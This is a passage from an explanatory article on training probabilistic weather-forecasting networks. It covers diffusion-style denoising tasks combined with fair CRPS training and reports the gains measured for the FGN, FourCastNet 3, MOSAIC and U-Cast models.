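where t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). A network sees X_t, t and the forecast input, and learns to predict X under squared error. Its best prediction is the mean of X given what it sees, and the slope of the log density of the corrupted outcome is

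[(1 − t) × predicted mean − X_t]/t².

A diffusion model can be trained without invertible layers, a determinant or a second network. Sampling takes more computation, because the network predicts the mean of all possible outcomes, which is not a draw from their distribution. To produce a draw, the model starts from noise and removes it in small stages, running the network at each one.

Park and colleagues combine this idea with the CRPS. Their network receives random numbers as well as the corrupted outcome, so it can return draws instead of a mean. Each training step picks a noise level at random, corrupts the true future to that level, makes at least two draws and minimises their fair CRPS. At t = 1, the corrupted future contains no information, so the task is ordinary forecasting and training only at this level is standard CRPS training. The other noise levels give the network easier tasks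 to train on, and the finished model can still forecast in a single run.

The practice tasks helped most when the network had to forecast several days ahead in one step, where ordinary CRPS training overfitted. The table shows the change in average CRPS for two network designs.

| Length of one step | FGN design | FourCastNet 3 design |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | −0.8% | −0.1% |
| 1 day | −1.8% | −2.6% |
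| 3 days | −9.4% | −8.1% |
| 5 days | −7.0% | −6.9% |

With the FGN design, however, six ordinary 12-hour steps gave better three-day forecasts than the improved three-day step. Their average normalised CRPS was 0.142, compared with 0.169 for the three-day step. With the practice tasks, the score for six 12-hour steps was also 0.142.

At higher resolution, the method gave smaller but widespread gains. For the MOSAIC model, it improved the CRPS for 787 of 840 combinations of variable and lead time. The CRPS for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard test variable, fell by about 3.5% at one day and 1.3% at ten. A second model, U-Cast, improved on 82% of the combinations, mostly by very little, but it was trained on the new tasks only during a short final stage.
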